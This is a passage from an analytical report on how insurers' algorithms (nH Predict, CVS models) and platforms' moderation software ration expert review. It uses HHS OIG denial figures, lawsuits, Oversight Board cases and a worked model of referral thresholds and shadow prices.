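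A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth bears more directly on those requests. It describes a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The subcommittee also noticed that UnitedHealthcare handled more than four times as many requests for home care in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. UnitedHealthcare replied that the increase was unrelated to denials of nursing stays. It said that it had started to require authorization for some home care and that patients had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic. All three insurers say that their software can only approve requests.

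In December 2022 UnitedHealthcare staff met to discuss using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. The stated aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee suspected that the company would correct only the denials that patients were likely to challenge. CVS had planned a model to predict the volume of appeals but never used it.

### The Inspector General's figures for 2024

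The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) investigated denials across the industry at the request of care providers' associations. One of these, LeadingAge, explained in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that earlier analyses had grouped all services together and so did not reflect its members' experience. HHS OIG collected the requests that the 19 largest Medicare Advantage organisations handled in June 2024 and published two reports in June 2026, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF combined the main results.

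| | Nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |

The three largest insurers denied a larger share of requests than the rest for the two more expensive kinds of hospital. MedCity News (2026) reported that for long-term care hospitals, CVS denied 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth Group 71%, compared with 42% at the other organisations. For rehabilitation hospitals, UnitedHealth Group denied 66%, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, compared with 41% elsewhere.

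Out of every 100 patients whom plans refused a nursing facility, 18 appealed and 17 won. Nobody knows how many of the other 82 would have won if they had appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 95% success rate on appeal is not an error rate for all denials. HHS OIG could not determine from the data how many denials were improper, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth Humana and CVS Denied Post Hospital Care*. For a 2022 report, HHS OIG examined a sample of denied requests for all kinds of service. It found that plans should have approved 13% of them, and that care after hospital was one of the areas where wrong denials were most likely.

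Winning an appeal does not undo all the harm of a denial, because an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average and many patients have to pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital. Plans also denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. HHS OIG did not establish why and asked Medicare's regulator to find out. Reviewers may assume that a nursing home can provide the care anyway.

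naviHealth handled half of all the requests for nursing facilities and denied 14%. Insurers that decided requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97% of them. At UnitedHealth Group the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

### Algorithm, spending or reviewers' time

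Insurers and contractors that don't use nH Predict denied only a slightly smaller share of requests than naviHealth did, which suggests that most of the denials would have happened without the algorithm. If naviHealth had denied 11% of its requests, as insurers did in-house, the denial rate for all nursing-facility requests would have been 10.5% instead of 12%. So naviHealth's higher rate accounts for about one denial in eight, or one in five if the comparison is with other contractors. Denial rates varied much more among individual insurers, from 0.4% to 23%.

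Even this gap may not be due to the algorithm. naviHealth may receive weaker requests than other companies do, and those companies may use similar software. The figures also cover only admissions, whereas the dispute about nH Predict is mostly about how soon a plan stops paying for a patient already in a facility. Testing whether the forecast makes plans stop paying sooner would require data on how long they paid for similar patients with and without it, and neither HHS OIG nor the subcommittee has published any.

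UnitedHealthcare states that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) accepted this because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it. Yet denials for these hospitals also rose steeply between 2019 and 2022. At its 2019 rates, UnitedHealthcare would have denied about 28,600 of the requests it received in 2022, but it denied about 74,500. About 15,400 of the 46,000 extra denials, or a third, were for these two kinds of hospital. If the company's statement also holds for 2019 to 2022, nH Predict cannot have caused those 15,400 denials.

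Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and it denied between 4.5% and 7.1% of nursing-facility requests each year from 2019 to 2022. The years are hard to compare because Humana suspended some authorization requirements during the pandemic, and its naviHealth contract may not have covered every request. Still, an insurer could evidently use naviHealth without a surge in denials. CVS was already denying 18.8% of nursing-facility requests in 2019, two years before it introduced AI to reduce its spending on those stays.

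The strongest evidence against naviHealth is the ninefold rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities, from 1.4% in 2019 to 4.1%, 7.3% and then 12.6%. UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth began work for its plans in July 2019, while the subcommittee found that the Medicare Advantage business was moving this care to naviHealth in March 2021. The timing suggests that the contractor mattered, but a contractor brings staff, training and checklists as well as an algorithm. According to Becker's, naviHealth also played a major part in high denial rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says the algorithm was not used.

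Training reviewers may be enough on its own to raise denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, and the subcommittee found no sign that software was responsible. In late 2021, more than 120 Humana reviewers attended sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and suggested ways to explain denials. Part of the rise was a return to the pre-pandemic rate, which was 57.3% in 2019.

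Insurers' wish to cut spending explains more of the pattern. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and facility requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance business, and Medicare Advantage was the largest source of the denials.

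Because so much more was at stake in a denial, CVS had reason to send requests to reviewers even when software could have approved them. In 2019 it tested two settings of a model for automatically approving hospital and facility requests.

| | Set to maximise savings | Set to maximise approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that staff would have denied | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for the insurer | $3.6 million gained | More than $400,000 lost |

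CVS called these approvals mistakes. At the setting for savings, they were ten times as common for care after hospital (5.2%) as for ordinary hospital admissions (0.5%). A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of requests for care after hospital, compared with 12.2% for Medicare Advantage admissions overall. Staff would have had to review the other 98%. CVS did not use the model for decisions during those years, and the one it introduced in May 2023 was applied only to nursing facilities. But the plan shows that when wrong approvals cost an insurer money and wrong denials do not, it might set its threshold to refer a great many requests to its experts so that they can deny some of them.

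An insurer whose main aim was to reduce its reviewers' workload could require prior authorization less often. CVS considered this but gave it a lower priority in March 2022 because the impact on lost savings was "too large to move forward". HealthDay also reported that for-profit plans denied more requests than nonprofit ones, which HHS OIG took as a sign that financial incentives may play a role.

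Saving reviewers' time was also an aim. In January 2019 CVS expected the division that handled Medicare Advantage to receive 16% more requests of one kind that year and to have 9% fewer reviewers. On its own, this aim should lead to more approvals, because an insurer whose software and nurses can approve but not deny saves a doctor's time only by approving. A goal at CVS shows how the two aims can combine. In January 2022 a senior employee proposed tracking how often staff referred requests to doctors, and a manager who replied linked success in avoiding "unnecessary" referrals to the doctors' denial rate. By that measure, a referral looks unnecessary if the doctor approves the request. The subcommittee warned that this could add to the pressure on doctors to deny.

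These insurers' software could leave many requests for experts to review, because experts were the ones who could deny them. This differs from the under-referral one might fear from a triage tool. A load target would do more harm where doctors are expected to deny quickly, since a quick denial saves both the doctor's time and the cost of the care.

### Whether the doctor's review is a real check

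Potter, citing the news site STAT, reports that naviHealth set a target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For the patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer than projected, but only if another left earlier than projected.

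Such a target would influence how long patients stay even if coordinators never denied anything, because they discuss the discharge date with the facility and decide which cases a physician has to review. It would also make the forecast seem more accurate than it is. If staff keep stays close to the projected length, the new data will match the projection whether or not patients were ready to leave. UnitedHealth Group maintains that medical directors review each case individually, and the court has not yet ruled on what happened.

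Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast to read a medical record. If the complaint is accurate, the software made the decisions and any wrong denials were misses, even though a doctor signed each one. This arrangement would still satisfy a law that only required a human to make every denial.

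Most reviewers presumably spend longer than a second, but automation bias could affect them too. CVS told the subcommittee that its reviewers could see the software's recommendations but had not been directed to read or rely on them. UnitedHealthcare gave reviewers another tool, which pointed them to important evidence in a patient's file and saved six to ten minutes per request. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. A reviewer can check the passages the tool points to and still miss something important elsewhere in the file.

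Reviewers are easiest to sway when the rules are vague. Some criteria depend on whether an illness is "complex enough" for further hospital care. In June 2020 Humana asked seven of its reviewers to judge the same request for a long-term care hospital, and four voted to deny it and three to approve it. When reviewers are so evenly divided, even a slight tendency to follow a number on the screen could change the outcome.

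UnitedHealthcare's test of its auto authorization model is the closest these documents come to an experiment on this question. Clinicians who used the model denied more requests than the original reviewers had. This shows that the tool changed decisions, but the minutes record no independent check of which decisions were right, so they don't show whether it improved them. A better experiment would give the same requests to two groups of reviewers and show the model's recommendations to only one. Some recommendations would be deliberately wrong, some toward approval and others toward denial, and physicians who had not seen them would determine the correct answers. The harm from automation bias could then be measured by how many more requests reviewers wrongly denied when they saw a recommendation to deny than when they reviewed the same requests without it.

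### The lawsuits

The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

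The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the question is whether they still did when the company used nH Predict. The plaintiffs could win by showing that the algorithm replaced the physicians, without proving how many denials were medically wrong.

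No court has yet decided whether it did. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs want compensation for the extra amount that members paid for plans that did not provide what was promised. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence against this claim. Humana faces a class action over nH Predict on nearly identical facts, and the PxDx case against Cigna is in a federal court in California. Potter described both cases as still under way in September 2026.

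The documents from the Minnesota case may explain more about the denials than the verdict. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators and medical directors, what nH Predict was meant to achieve, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save on care after hospital by buying naviHealth. It also ordered the company to release policies going back to 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the algorithm was introduced. These records could show whether the goal was lower spending, less work for reviewers or both. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the algorithm's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts cannot run nH Predict on past patients and compare its forecasts with the care those patients needed.

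## What content moderation shows

A social media company that closes a user's report unread saves mainly a moderator's time, whereas an insurer that wrongly denies a request may save the cost of a hospital stay. Content moderation therefore shows more clearly the effect of trying to save experts' time, separate from other motives. The largest companies also suddenly lost much of their moderators' time in 2020, and some have since begun to reduce human review by choice.

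### The path of a report

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its software removes most rule-breaking posts before anyone reports them. The software may remove a post at once if it rates the post as nearly certain to break the rules, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Less certain cases go into a queue for moderators, along with posts that users have reported.

Software then ranks the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. It also sends each post to moderators with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. Before Meta ranked posts this way, moderators spent most of their time on users' reports, many of them about posts that were mild or clearly allowed.

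Software can close a user's report at several points before a moderator sees it. If the software can analyse the post, it will "automatically take action—or not", in Meta's words. It may close a report it rates as low-risk to save moderators' time, or close one that no moderator has reached within a time limit, which was 48 hours in one case from India. The user can appeal, but software may close the appeal too.

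The post may also match an entry in a *bank*, a library of images and videos that moderators have already judged. The software then applies the earlier decision to every copy. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes how this went wrong in one case in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). A moderator had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and the software removed it across the platform without anyone judging how other users were using it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case.

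Ranking the queue is sensible when moderators cannot read every report, but combined with a time limit, it makes the referral threshold depend on how busy they are. Suppose moderators can read 300 reports in 48 hours and 1,000 arrive, so they read the top 300 and the rest expire. If a crisis raises the total to 3,000 with a similar mix of reports, a post that would have ranked 250th now ranks about 750th and expires unread.

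The problem is worse in some languages, because a moderator who reads only Amharic cannot help with a long queue in Polish. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* describes an internal note in which an employee explained that hate speech is expensive to review partly because Facebook has to staff queues with local speakers all over the world. A language with two moderators loses half its review capacity when one of them is ill.

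Software also tends to be weaker in these languages because it has less text to learn from. Facebook had no list of local slurs for some countries, according to Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*. The Oversight Board reviewed a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves". Meta's software did not recognise this as a call for suicide, and the post stayed up. The languages with the fewest moderators may therefore also have the software that is worst at identifying which reports need a moderator.

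### The shortage of 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send moderators home, where many could not review the worst material. This natural experiment shows what happened to the same platforms when expert time suddenly became scarce.

YouTube's software normally flags videos for moderators, who allow millions of them to stay up each quarter. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, with fewer moderators available, the company chose to let the software remove flagged videos without a check. This meant taking down more harmless videos, but limiting removals to what the remaining moderators could check would have left more harmful ones up.

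| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from MyJoyOnline for the first quarter and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) for the second. The appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, the two areas where YouTube accepted the most errors.

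Like the overturn rate for insurers' denials, the 50% success rate covers only the decisions that people appealed. Creators also had less reason to appeal than usual, because YouTube had stopped penalising accounts when software removed a video without human review, unless YouTube was very confident of the violation. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, but appeals were just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so a company that tracked only the appeal rate would have missed the increase.

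Some of Facebook's errors went in the other direction. Rosen (2020), the Facebook executive in charge of this work, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer moderators the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. The table combines figures from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and the company's own reports, including Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

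| Posts acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
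| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

These counts depend on how much harmful material people posted and how well the software found it, so they don't directly measure misses. On Facebook, action on self-harm posts fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the next, and moderators were at work for most of that quarter. Facebook also later revised its self-harm figures, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. Instagram's figures are better evidence, because action on self-harm fell by four-fifths when moderators left and recovered as some of them returned, though better software may also have helped the recovery.

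The same shortage had opposite effects because the companies' software treated uncertain cases differently. YouTube let its software remove a suspicious video when nobody could check it. On Facebook, an uncertain post usually stayed up until a moderator reached it, so fewer moderators meant fewer removals. This mattered most for self-harm, where Facebook relied heavily on moderators to judge posts and to supply the examples that let software find copies. Software probably has trouble telling whether a post about self-harm is a plea for help or an encouragement to others.

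Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled despite the shortage, just after it had extended automatic detection in several languages. Some of these removals were probably wrong, but Facebook had almost stopped hearing appeals. It let users register disagreement but told them it probably would not review the post again. It also did not measure how often people saw violent content or adult nudity that quarter, because it prioritized removing harmful posts. Measurement uses expert time too, so a shortage can both cause more errors and prevent them from being counted. YouTube's errors are better known because it assigned extra staff to appeals.

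Meta later deliberately shifted its errors in the same direction as YouTube's. At the start of the war in Gaza in 2023, it temporarily let software remove posts from Israel and Gaza at a lower level of certainty. The software then missed less forbidden material, but it also removed many permitted posts, including a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa hospital. The software also rejected the user's appeal on the basis of a score, and no person reviewed the removal or the appeal. A platform short of moderators can therefore trade one kind of error for the other, but it can reduce both only with better software or more review.

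### What Facebook's cost documents proposed

Facebook had considered reviewing fewer reports well before the pandemic. The note about the cost of local-language queues, "Cost control: a hate speech exploration", is dated 6 August 2019. It was among the thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the US authorities and the press in 2021.

Facebook was spending more than $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech, according to *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (Aryan, Mukul and Singh, Indian Express). About three-quarters of the cost came from reviewing posts that users or other outsiders had reported, and a quarter from posts that Facebook had found itself. An earlier plan had called for cutting the cost of hate-speech review by 15% by the end of June 2019. The August note suggested saving more by reviewing fewer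 user reports, fewer posts found by software and fewer appeals. Its author wrote that the question was "how far we can cut without eliminating our ability to review user reports", and proposed ignoring "benign" reports and asking users to think harder before they requested a second review.

This is an explicit load target. The case for it was that moderators acted on "at best 25%" of reported posts, so at least three reviews in four ended with the post staying up. But 25% is a high rate of need. If Facebook had closed 1,000 of these reports at random, up to 250 would have been misses, compared with 20 in the worked example of a triage service at the start of this report. A filter for benign reports would have to be very good to make up for that difference, and the published extracts contain no estimate of how many harmful posts it would let through.

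The 25% figure also depends on moderators being right. In an experiment published in January 2020, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. According to Gizmodo, moderators took down about half. The researchers may have read the rules more strictly than Facebook did, but moderators were probably wrong about some of the reported posts that looked benign in the company's data.

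Facebook replied that the note "does not advocate for any budget cuts" and discussed how to remove more hate speech with the same effort. It said it had increased the hours its teams spent on hate speech every year, but did not tell the Indian Express how much it spent each year or how that had changed since 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time moderators spent on users' complaints about hate speech, in an article partly reprinted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. Facebook also added steps to its reporting form, which sharply reduced complaints, according to Journal passages quoted by Slashdot. Facebook said it had spent the savings on better algorithms. Both accounts could be true if total hours rose while the hours spent on users' reports fell.

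Making it harder to complain also made the software look better. Facebook publishes a *proactive rate*, the share of posts it acts on that it found before any user reported them. If software finds 80 posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 20, the proactive rate is 80%. If the company then reviews half as many reports and removes only 10 posts because of them, the rate rises to 89%, although the software has not improved and 10 more harmful posts stay up.

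This did not cause all of the rise in the published figures. When the proactive rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 89% to 95% in the spring of 2020, the number of posts removed after users' reports stayed roughly the same (1.1 million, then 1.2 million), so the software was removing more. But the rate counts only posts that were removed. Facebook's own staff estimated in March 2021 that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech, and 0.6% of all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

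Rosen (2021) answered in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the best measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech, and that it had fallen to 0.05%. Facebook also shows suspicious posts to fewer people when it is not certain enough to remove them. These steps can reduce harm to the public, but they leave reports from people who were personally attacked unanswered.

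### Reports and appeals that nobody read

The Oversight Board reviewed a case in which someone posted a cartoon on Instagram in September 2020 that questioned whether the Holocaust had killed six million Jews. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial five weeks later. Users reported the post six times. Software handled four of the reports, and either rated the post as permitted or closed the report under a policy that Meta had introduced during the pandemic to reduce moderators' workload. Moderators read the other two reports and wrongly left the post up. A user appealed in May 2023, and software closed the appeal under the same policy, more than three years after the pandemic began.

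The two mistakes by moderators were ordinary errors, and more referrals might not have helped. The appeal is different because Meta recognised the violation once its staff looked again. When the Board asked whether the pandemic policy had ended, Meta replied in *Holocaust Denial Post* in March 2024 that it no longer closed appeals because of the pandemic. It had changed how the automation worked but kept the internal label "COVID-19" because it was difficult to remove. A measure for an emergency shortage had become a normal part of the service, and users whose appeals went through the system were now told that the decision was a standard one "made by our technology as intended".

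The Board also asked how well Meta removed Holocaust denial, but Meta could not provide data, according to The Hill's *Meta urged to better track enforcement of Holocaust denial content*. Moderators labelled such posts only as hate speech, so nobody could count them separately. Meta agreed to analyse its accuracy in selected countries and give the results to the Board. The Oversight Board later recounted that when it asked Meta to publish accuracy figures comparable across languages, Meta again offered to share data confidentially.

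In another case, a user reported a sexually explicit, AI-generated image that resembled an Indian public figure. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it and then the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took the case, according to the Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*. Meta had already removed a similar image of an American public figure and added it to an image bank because news media had covered it. A private person who cannot attract press attention would be in the same position as the Indian woman.

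The Board chooses cases that raise important problems, so they are not a fair sample of Meta's decisions. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Meta declined to say how many reports it closed without human review. The article also describes a small, accidental check. Its reporter had flagged several hostile comments under a post about transgender people, and Facebook removed none of them. It classed some as permitted and said it could not review others because of "a high volume of reports". After the reporter contacted Facebook's press office, the company removed all but three. A press complaint probably gets a more sympathetic reading than an ordinary one, but the result is what one would expect if the system was closing reports that a moderator would have upheld.

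The Board's findings include wrongful removals as well as misses. After it criticised the removal of a breast cancer awareness post, Meta improved the software's ability to recognise such posts. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent moderators 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. The better model increased referrals because the old one had been overconfident.

### Replacing moderators since 2025

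The companies now have much better software and are using it for work they once reserved for people. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of jobs in its British moderation team at risk as it moved more of the work to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years to find scams, illegal content and other severe violations more accurately. It also planned to rely less on outside firms that supply moderators, such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

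Meta moved quickly, and by June large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. For some kinds of content, the share could pass 90% by the end of the year. That figure is a share of review work, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents it as a share of staff. The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and described it as part of a wider effort to cut costs. Meta's stated aim was accuracy, so here too a target for reducing human workload was paired with a claim about quality.

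*Meta launches global AI support* (Particle News) reports that in Meta's early tests, AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The figures Meta gave in November 2026, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), are broader and more modest. On average, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more real violations.

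If these figures hold in everyday use, replacing moderators reduces both kinds of error. That is quite possible, since the old comparison between crude software and careful moderators is out of date. But the figures are relative to how well moderators perform. If moderators had found 50 of every 100 violations, as in Carlson's experiment, software that found 10% more would find 55 and miss 45. An average can also hide poor results in particular languages, and Meta's statement does not give results by language. The statement also compares software with people one decision at a time, so it does not show what happens once the people who used to correct the software are gone.

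*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which Meta employees said the company's push to moderate content with AI had produced "a mess". They said the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and users found it harder to reach someone who could correct a mistake. The employees gave no error rates, and those who fear for their jobs may notice mainly the new system's failures. But their complaint about appeals matches what users told the Oversight Board in 2026. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many users whose accounts Meta had disabled believed no person had reviewed the decision, even on appeal.

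Meta says people still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals against the loss of an account. European Union law forbids large platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Whether these safeguards work depends on how much time the remaining staff have for each case.

Apart from cost, the best argument for automating moderation is that the work harms moderators. People who review abuse and violence all day can suffer psychological injury, and some at Facebook's contractors told the Verge in 2019 that they used drugs and dark humour to cope. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur as saying that critics object both when people do this work and when AI does it. Automating the work of doctors or insurance reviewers does not spare people harm to the same degree. The argument is strongest for copies of known images, which nobody needs to look at again, and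 weaker for uncertain cases. Ranking the queue by severity also means that the remaining moderators may see a higher proportion of terrible material than before, with fewer colleagues to share it.

### Who does the work instead

Some of the time platforms save becomes work for other people. The Oversight Board warned that victims of fake sexual images may have to search for every copy and report each one. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, runs a helpdesk that received 106 cases targeting women in the first half of 2026. SMEX says platforms have become slower to respond to reports of online violence. Its staff then have to press the companies on behalf of people whose reports went unanswered.

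Load shifting is more serious when software reports suspected child abuse. In the United States, a platform that finds apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images to known abuse material and reported them, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening them. Other appeals courts have disagreed, but where the ruling applies, saving a moderator the few seconds it takes to open an image may mean that an investigator has to spend time applying for a warrant.

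Mistaken reports add to investigators' work. Moderators who review the software's findings before the company reports them can discard a family's bath-time photograph; otherwise, an investigator has to do it. Even a low error rate matters because the volumes are so large. Facebook acted on 12.4 million pieces of child nudity and sexual exploitation content in the third quarter of 2020. If 1% of such a total led to needless reports, the police and the clearing house would have to sort through 124,000 of them in three months, and urgent reports about a child in danger would wait in the same queue.

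More cautious software makes this problem worse. A platform that fears missing an abused child has good reason to report anything suspicious, and doing so takes it almost no effort once moderators no longer check. In the platform's own figures, this looks like fewer misses and less expert time, but it makes more work for investigators, who are also scarce experts. Meta says it will keep people involved in reports to law enforcement. If those people open each file before sending it, they can avoid the warrant problem and remove obvious mistakes, but then Meta saves less of their time.

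## Setting the referral threshold when expert time is scarce

A service that cannot review every request has to choose which ones to close without review. If its software can estimate how likely each request is to need an expert, a short calculation gives the best choice. The same calculation shows how much harm a buyer accepts for each review saved, so it can also be used to judge a load target.

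### The rule when experts have enough time

Let p be the probability that a request needs an expert, and let L be the harm of a miss. Closing the request then does expected harm of p × L. Let c be the cost of a review, including the expert's time and any inconvenience to the person who made the request. If experts always decide correctly, a review removes the risk of a miss, so the system should refer the request when

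p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

Suppose L is 200 and c is 2, in the same unit. The referral threshold is then 2/200, or 1%. If a request has a 3% probability of need, the expected harm of closing it is 6, which is more than c, so the system should refer it. At 0.5%, the expected harm is 1, which is less than c, so the system should close it.

Many clinicians would hesitate to put a number on L, but they may find it easier to say how many needless reviews they would accept to find one person who needs an expert. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts depression after childbirth, uses a measure, net benefit, that converts between the two. It counts each needless treatment as P/(1 − P) of a correct one, where P is the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, this weight is 1/99, which suits someone who would accept 99 needless reviews for each case found. At 4% the number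 of reviews is 24, and at 6% it is about 16.

The rule works only if the estimates of p are accurate, meaning that about 4 in 100 requests scored at 4% need an expert. A language model's apparent confidence can be a poor substitute for such estimates. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer each of a set of medical exam questions 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other only 68%.

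L also varies between requests. A 1% chance of a heart attack can deserve a review more than a 20% chance of an ear infection, so a system that handles both should rank requests by p × L instead of p alone.

### The value of the next review

When experts cannot review every request above the 1% threshold, the system should refer the requests where a review does the most good first and continue until the experts' time runs out. In the running example, 200 of 10,000 requests need an expert, and the experts can review 1,500. Suppose the last request they have time for has a p of 4%.

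The next request in line also has a p of about 4%. Reviewing it would avoid expected harm of 8 at a cost of 2, a gain of 6, but the experts have no time left. Call this lost gain k, the value of expert time to the next request in line. Any request that the system does refer takes time that could have gone to that one, so a review has to be worth k as well as c. The system should refer a request when

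p × L > c + k, or equivalently p > (c + k) / L.

With k at 6, the threshold is 8/200, or 4%, as it should be. If reviews differ in length, the buyer can set k per minute, so that a request that takes twice as long to review needs twice the expected benefit to justify referral.

Economists call k a shadow price. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a general version of the rule for people and AI models that can each take only a fixed share of the work. The best policy subtracts a shadow price from each one's expected performance on a task and gives the task to whichever then scores highest. With one expert and one model, the expert should get the tasks where their advantage over the model is greatest. These are not always the hardest tasks, because the expert may do no better than the model on some of those.

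A buyer can also use k to decide whether to hire more experts. In the example, one more review would avoid harm of 8, so it would be worth paying for even at nearly four times its present cost. Suppose that 1,000 of the closed requests have a p between 1% and 4%, averaging 2%. Reviewing them all at the present cost would cost 2,000 and prevent 20 misses that would have done 4,000 in harm.

Some capacity limits can be relaxed at extra cost. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculated how much of a model's benefit a hospital loses when capacity is limited, such as when it has only three intensive care beds. The hospital recovered some of the loss if it could convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, although each needless admission then cost more. Similarly, if the service in the example could call in extra doctors at a cost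 of 7 per review, it should use them for requests above 3.5%. This would lower k from 6 to 5.

### The price of a load target

Suppose the buyer sets a target of 1,200 referrals, although the experts have time for 1,500. To meet the target, the supplier raises the threshold from 4% to 6%, and the system closes another 300 requests. If p averages 5% among those requests, 15 of them needed an expert.

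| | Enough experts | 1,500 reviews available | Target of 1,200 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral threshold | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Implied k | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Referrals | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Misses | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 20% | 27.5% |

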